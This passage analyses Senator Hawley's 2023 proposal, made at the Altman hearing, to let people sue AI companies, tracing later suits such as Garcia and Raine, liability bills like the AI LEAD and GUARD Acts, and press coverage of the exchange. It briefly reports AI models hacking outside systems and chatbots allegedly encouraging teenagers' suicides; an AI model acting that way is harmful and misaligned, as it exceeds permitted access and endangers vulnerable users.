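The best-known early test of Altman's question was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. The judge declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026.

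The case took about 15 months, much less than the ten years Marcus had warned about. But a settlement sets no precedent, so it left the free speech question open for the next family that sues. Congress could not settle that question by statute either, because the First Amendment would also limit Hawley's right of action.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. In the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they brought state-law claims for negligence and defective design. OpenAI raised Section 230 and denied responsibility, saying that Adam had misused the product and that ChatGPT had repeatedly told him to seek help.

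OpenAI and Character.AI both changed their products while facing lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025. This is some evidence for Hawley's claim that the threat of litigation changes behaviour, although Congress and the Federal Trade Commission were also pressuring both companies.

More suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three suits against OpenAI in San Francisco that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These cases show that people can sue AI companies without the law Hawley proposed, but it is less clear how often they will win.

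### The bills that followed

Three weeks after the hearing, Hawley announced five principles for AI legislation. *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023), published by his Senate office, lists private rights of action first, but its fifth principle is a licensing system. In September 2023 he and Blumenthal published a framework in which an independent oversight body would license advanced AI models and audit the companies making them. The framework would also allow private lawsuits and exclude AI from Section 230.

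This is hard to reconcile with Hawley's argument about capture, since companies would want to control a body that decides who may build AI. The framework did call for strict conflict-of-interest rules to reduce the risk, and private suits would give people another remedy if the oversight body failed. So the plan is defensible, but by then Hawley was proposing lawsuits alongside an agency instead of in place of one. Altman moved the other way, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership.

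Hawley came closest to his original proposal with the AI LEAD Act, which he and Durbin introduced in September 2025. The Act would classify AI systems as products, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. People could sue a developer over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise or a product that was dangerous when sold, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. They would have to show a sufficiently direct link between the product and the harm. State law would remain in force except where it conflicted with the Act, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes, so the Act would add to the suits people can already bring.

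The bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 BillTrack50 still listed this as the last action. Two more senators, Welch and Angus King, became cosponsors in March 2026. Of the selected bills in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without the subject's consent, had become law.

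Hawley has had more success with the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously in April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). It relies on criminal penalties and does not let families sue. When a reporter asked about adding that right, Hawley said, "I think there's more to do," according to a story on ArcaMax. Blumenthal argued that technology companies should support the bill because it lacks a right to sue, which suggests he thought they most wanted to avoid lawsuits.

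Hawley has also kept asking for government oversight. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that he and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a federal programme to test advanced AI systems, which their bill would place in the Department of Energy. Later that September, he announced another liability bill after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. Roll Call reports that it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so the bill is narrower than the right to sue he described in 2023, when he said "it can be anybody".

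Other members of Congress have taken up liability. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senate negotiators have debated a duty of care for developers, but it would concern "catastrophic risks", according to Rozen (2026) in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. They were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model's release, which is very different from compensating a misled voter or an injured patient.

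## How the press reported the exchange

Most news stories about the hearing focused on Altman asking Congress to regulate his industry, and Hawley had a small part in them. In a sample of ten news outlets, only one reported his proposal to let people sue AI companies, and three didn't name him.

### The remarks that reporters used

Gizmodo devoted a page to Hawley's comparison of AI to the printing press and the atom bomb, *Sen. Josh Hawley Says AI Could Be the Next Printing Press*. The comparison is also his only quotation in Courthouse News' *Senate grills leader at ChatGPT outfit on risks of AI proliferation*, which introduced it by paraphrasing him as saying that "the window is rapidly closing" for the government to put AI to good use. Hawley was more hopeful, saying that the answer had not yet been written and that Americans could help to write it. He did not mention a closing window.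 Haste probably explains some of this, since the same story quotes Blumenthal as fearing a "booming" industrial revolution where the transcript has "looming".

CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) reported Hawley's question about elections and Altman's answer, "I'm nervous about it." It also stated as fact that models like ChatGPT "can already predict public opinion with accuracy". This was Hawley's claim, based on a study of a much older and weaker model whose predictions were only moderately good.

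CBS also quoted Hawley's list of harms, but changed "potentially the degradation of free elections" to "destabilization of elections". It left out his remarks about IBM and reported that the company would pause hiring for "roughly a third of the company's headcount, or 7,800 positions". CBS was right that IBM had talked about hiring, not layoffs, but wrong to apply the forecast to the whole company. The forecast covered only back-office jobs, a small part of IBM's workforce. Hawley had limited his figure to staff who don't deal with customers.

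Other outlets reported Altman's answer about elections without saying who had asked the question. VOA's *ChatGPT Chief Calls for AI Regulation* (2023) opened with the answer. CNN's coverage and Al Jazeera's *Five key takeaways from OpenAI’s CEO Sam Altman’s Senate hearing* both quoted Altman calling the manipulation of voters one of "my areas of greatest concern", and neither named Hawley. His question therefore influenced the coverage more than the mentions of his name suggest. ABC's *OpenAI CEO warns Senate* (Zahn, 2023) did not name Hawley or use any answer to his questions.

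Many outlets reprint stories from the Associated Press (AP), a wire service. Its report, which The Christian Science Monitor published as *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), names Hawley but uses the statement he had issued for the hearing and nothing he said in the room. An earlier version, O'Brien's *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (2023), quotes the statement more fully. The later version changes his "security" to "national security", which is narrower.

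Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023) gave the most attention to Hawley's questions about personal data, and treated data privacy as one of the hearing's six themes. Axios quoted Hawley on "the war of attention" (the transcript has "war for attention") and reported Marcus's doubt about whether OpenAI's business model would survive its partnership with Microsoft.

### The lawsuit proposal

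The Verge was the only outlet in the sample to report Hawley's proposal, in *Congress hates Big Tech — but it still seems optimistic about AI*. The article quoted his complaint that agencies get captured and his question, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" It left out Altman's reply that he thought people could already sue and Marcus's reply that lawsuits would be too slow.

The only thing Axios reported from Hawley was his question about whether Altman thought OpenAI should be liable for harming people. It printed the most informative part of Altman's answer, that people could sue under existing laws and that clearer laws would be a good thing. It also predicted that ideas for new kinds of liability "could crop up", but did not mention that Hawley had suggested one that day.

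A week later, Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* quoted an interview in which Hawley said he wanted it to be "abundantly clear" that AI developers can be sued. Roll Call also noted the senators' "keen interest" in holding AI companies accountable in court. It did not mention his exchange with Altman on the subject.

Gizmodo's *Altman Asks Lawmakers If ChatGPT Users Can Sue Him* misreported the exchange. In its account, Hawley asks what recourse users have, and Altman, who "seemed perplexed", asks, "Can't people sue us?" Gizmodo then calls the answer "concerningly unclear" and quotes him as saying, "I don't know yet, exactly what the right answer here is."

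Gizmodo joined two remarks that Altman made to different senators. He made one to Durbin in the first round, and eleven other senators questioned the witnesses before he made the other to Hawley. Durbin had asked what the history of Section 230 could teach Congress about AI, and Altman said he did not know how a new liability framework should divide responsibility among the companies that make AI, those that build on it and the people who use it. His exchange with Hawley was about whether people can sue under existing law. The Senate Judiciary Committee transcript shows Altman going on to say that there were "a lot of other laws" under which people could sue OpenAI. He was hesitant and asked Hawley to forgive his ignorance, but his answer was broadly correct. By joining the remarks, Gizmodo made him look as if he had no idea whether anyone could take his company to court. It also left out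 Hawley's proposal, which reduced the senator's part to asking a question that Altman couldn't answer.

Axios described a consensus against giving chatbots the same immunity as social media companies. This is much closer to the transcript than Gizmodo's report that lawmakers and experts disagreed on the question. Nobody at the hearing argued for immunity, and Marcus called Hawley's idea of a law excluding generative AI from Section 230 "an important start".

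Of the ten outlets in the sample, only The Verge reported Hawley's proposal to let people sue. Axios, Gizmodo and Roll Call each reported something else about Hawley and liability, and AP, CNN, ABC, CBS, Al Jazeera and Courthouse News reported nothing on the subject. The sample is a small part of all the coverage, so the exact proportion means little, but these are not obscure outlets, and most of their readers would not have known about the proposal.

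### A friendly audience

Press reports mainly contrasted the hearing with earlier ones, at which senators had attacked technology executives such as Mark Zuckerberg. In the New York Times article *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Urges A.I. Regulation in Senate Hearing*, Kang (2023) wrote that Altman "had a friendly audience". The Verge described a "largely friendly tone", AP called the questioning polite, and Axios described a honeymoon but warned that lawmakers might turn on Altman as the effects of AI became clearer.

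Hawley began his first round by establishing that he and Altman were both from Missouri. When Altman called it a great place, Hawley joked that this was "the takeaway from today's hearing". He then asked for help understanding the technology.

Press accounts of a friendly hearing fit Hawley's second round of questions less well. He asked Altman whether he was comfortable with "all of the potential ramifications" of existing AI, told the witnesses that Congress should make their companies liable in court, and asked how IBM would like a $100 billion lawsuit. He also argued against the new agency that Altman had asked for. Hawley thanked everyone and was never rude, so the exchange was much less hostile than the Zuckerberg hearings. But a reader who knew only that Altman and the senators agreed on regulation would have missed Hawley's disagreement with Altman about what kind.

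None of the outlets explained why they gave the agency so much more space than lawsuits. The simplest explanation is that people at the hearing talked about it more. Graham and Welch pressed for an agency, Altman and Marcus both supported one, and The Verge wrote that it was the idea "discussed the most". Only Hawley proposed a new right to sue, and he spent a few minutes on it.

Timing probably mattered too, because Hawley made his proposal near the end of a hearing that lasted almost three hours, and reporters were writing while it was still going on. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) is timestamped 1:27 p.m. Washington time, 33 minutes after Blumenthal closed the hearing. CNN's story still says that Montgomery "will be" testifying, and all its quotations from the hearing come from the opening statements or the first two senators'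 questions.

But lateness cannot explain every omission. CBS included Hawley's list of harms, which came just before his lawsuit proposal, and Booker's prediction that "nobody's pausing", which came just after it. It left out the proposal and didn't mention that Hawley had brought up the pause. ABC published its story almost five hours after the hearing ended, and Roll Call published a week after the hearing.

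A better explanation for these cases is that the agency was part of the main story and lawsuits were not. A chief executive asking the government to license his own company is unusual, and Durbin said at the hearing that he could not recall anything like it. A senator wanting people to be able to sue technology companies is much less surprising, particularly when the senator is Hawley, whose line The Verge described as similar to the one he took on other technology companies.

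### Hawley's own account

The press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, dated the same day, gave lawsuits far more prominence than the news reports did. Its headline includes "Company Liability," and it quotes at length his proposal for a federal right of action. Reporters who missed the end of the hearing could have learned about the proposal from the release.

The release from Hawley's office also left out the pause, the claim about IBM, Altman's "Can't people sue us?" and all of Marcus's objections. It shortened Hawley's question about elections with an ellipsis, which removed his remarks about Google Search, one of the weakest parts of his case. It cut off Altman's reply after "one of my areas of greatest concern", so Altman seems to be worried about exactly what Hawley had described. In the transcript, he goes on to describe a wider worry about manipulation, which he calls "a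 broader version" of Hawley's point.

The press release's quotations are close to the transcript, but someone who read only the release would think that nobody had answered Hawley's proposal. His office did something similar in June in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, which announced the two senators' bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity and called the hearing "landmark." All three witnesses had agreed that Congress needed to act, as that release stated, but they had not agreed that the action should be lawsuits.

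### What commentators thought

The most detailed judgment of Hawley's idea came in June 2023 in *Decoding the Discussion*, an essay in the AI newsletter Last Week in AI. The essay complains that the hearing "largely neglected" the role of the courts and credits Hawley with "fully zeroing in on legal accountability". It agrees with Marcus that existing law was inadequate but disagrees with the conclusion he drew. It argues that Congress should fix the gaps in the law, because an agency would also need clear legal standards for settling disputes and dealing with developers who ignore its rules. It also warns that AI companies might use the First Amendment to avoid liability.

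This is a good reply to Marcus's point about gaps, but it doesn't answer his point about speed. It also supports only part of what Hawley said, because the author wanted every branch of government involved, whereas Hawley had offered lawsuits as an alternative to an agency.

Other judgments of Hawley were about his politics. In *Josh Hawley Wants the Government To Silence A.I*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Soave (2023) accused him of "once again pursuing misguided tech regulation". Gizmodo called him a "Capitol Hill attack booster", a reference to 6 January 2021 that does not describe his views on AI.

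When Hawley published his principles for AI legislation three weeks after the hearing, some reporters treated him as a newcomer. The Washington Times (2023) said he was "joining the fray" because he didn't want to be left out, and Axios' *Scoop* (2023) wrote that he "enters the AI chat". This was fair with respect to legislation, since he had not yet introduced an AI bill, but he had already proposed the first principle on his list, the right to sue, in front of Altman at the hearing.

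Commentators who judged the senators as a group were divided. Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023) described the bipartisan calls for stronger rules as welcome and surprising. It mentioned Hawley for his remark about "the power of the few" and discussed audits, licensing and a new agency, but not lawsuits. The New Yorker was less impressed, running Halpern (2023) under the headline *Congress Really Wants to Regulate A.I., but No One Seems to Know How*. Hawley is a partial exception to that headline, since he had a specific mechanism in mind and told Altman, "We know how to do that."

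Common Dreams' *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI* (2023) objected to the New Yorker's headline for a different reason. It argued that describing lawmakers as baffled by AI excuses them for doing nothing, and pointed out that many members of Congress owned shares in companies their committees could affect. It also criticised "chummy hearings" with AI executives. Last Week in AI reported that analysts worried the friendliness of this hearing made regulatory capture more likely. Most of the stories about the hearing's friendly mood did not mention that Hawley had raised the danger of capture there.

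### Looking back from 2025 and 2026

Later writers have returned to the hearing mostly because of Altman. Fortune noted that he hardly mentioned AI safety when he testified again in May 2025. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reported that the mood in Congress had also "shifted dramatically" against regulation.

At the 2023 hearing, Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting next to him. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) wrote that he had believed Altman then but "probably shouldn't have". He also wrote that OpenAI had been lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI law while Altman was asking Congress for regulation. If that is right, most outlets portrayed Altman too generously in May 2023.

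Marcus was kinder to Hawley. He reprinted the passage about the printing press and the atom bomb and wrote that Hawley had "seemed sincerely interested in how to regulate AI", but that the Trump administration's opposition to regulation was now drowning him out. Marcus did not mention the proposal for lawsuits, though he had argued with Hawley about it in person. Eight months later, Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) described Hawley as breaking with many Republicans by opposing attempts to block state AI laws.
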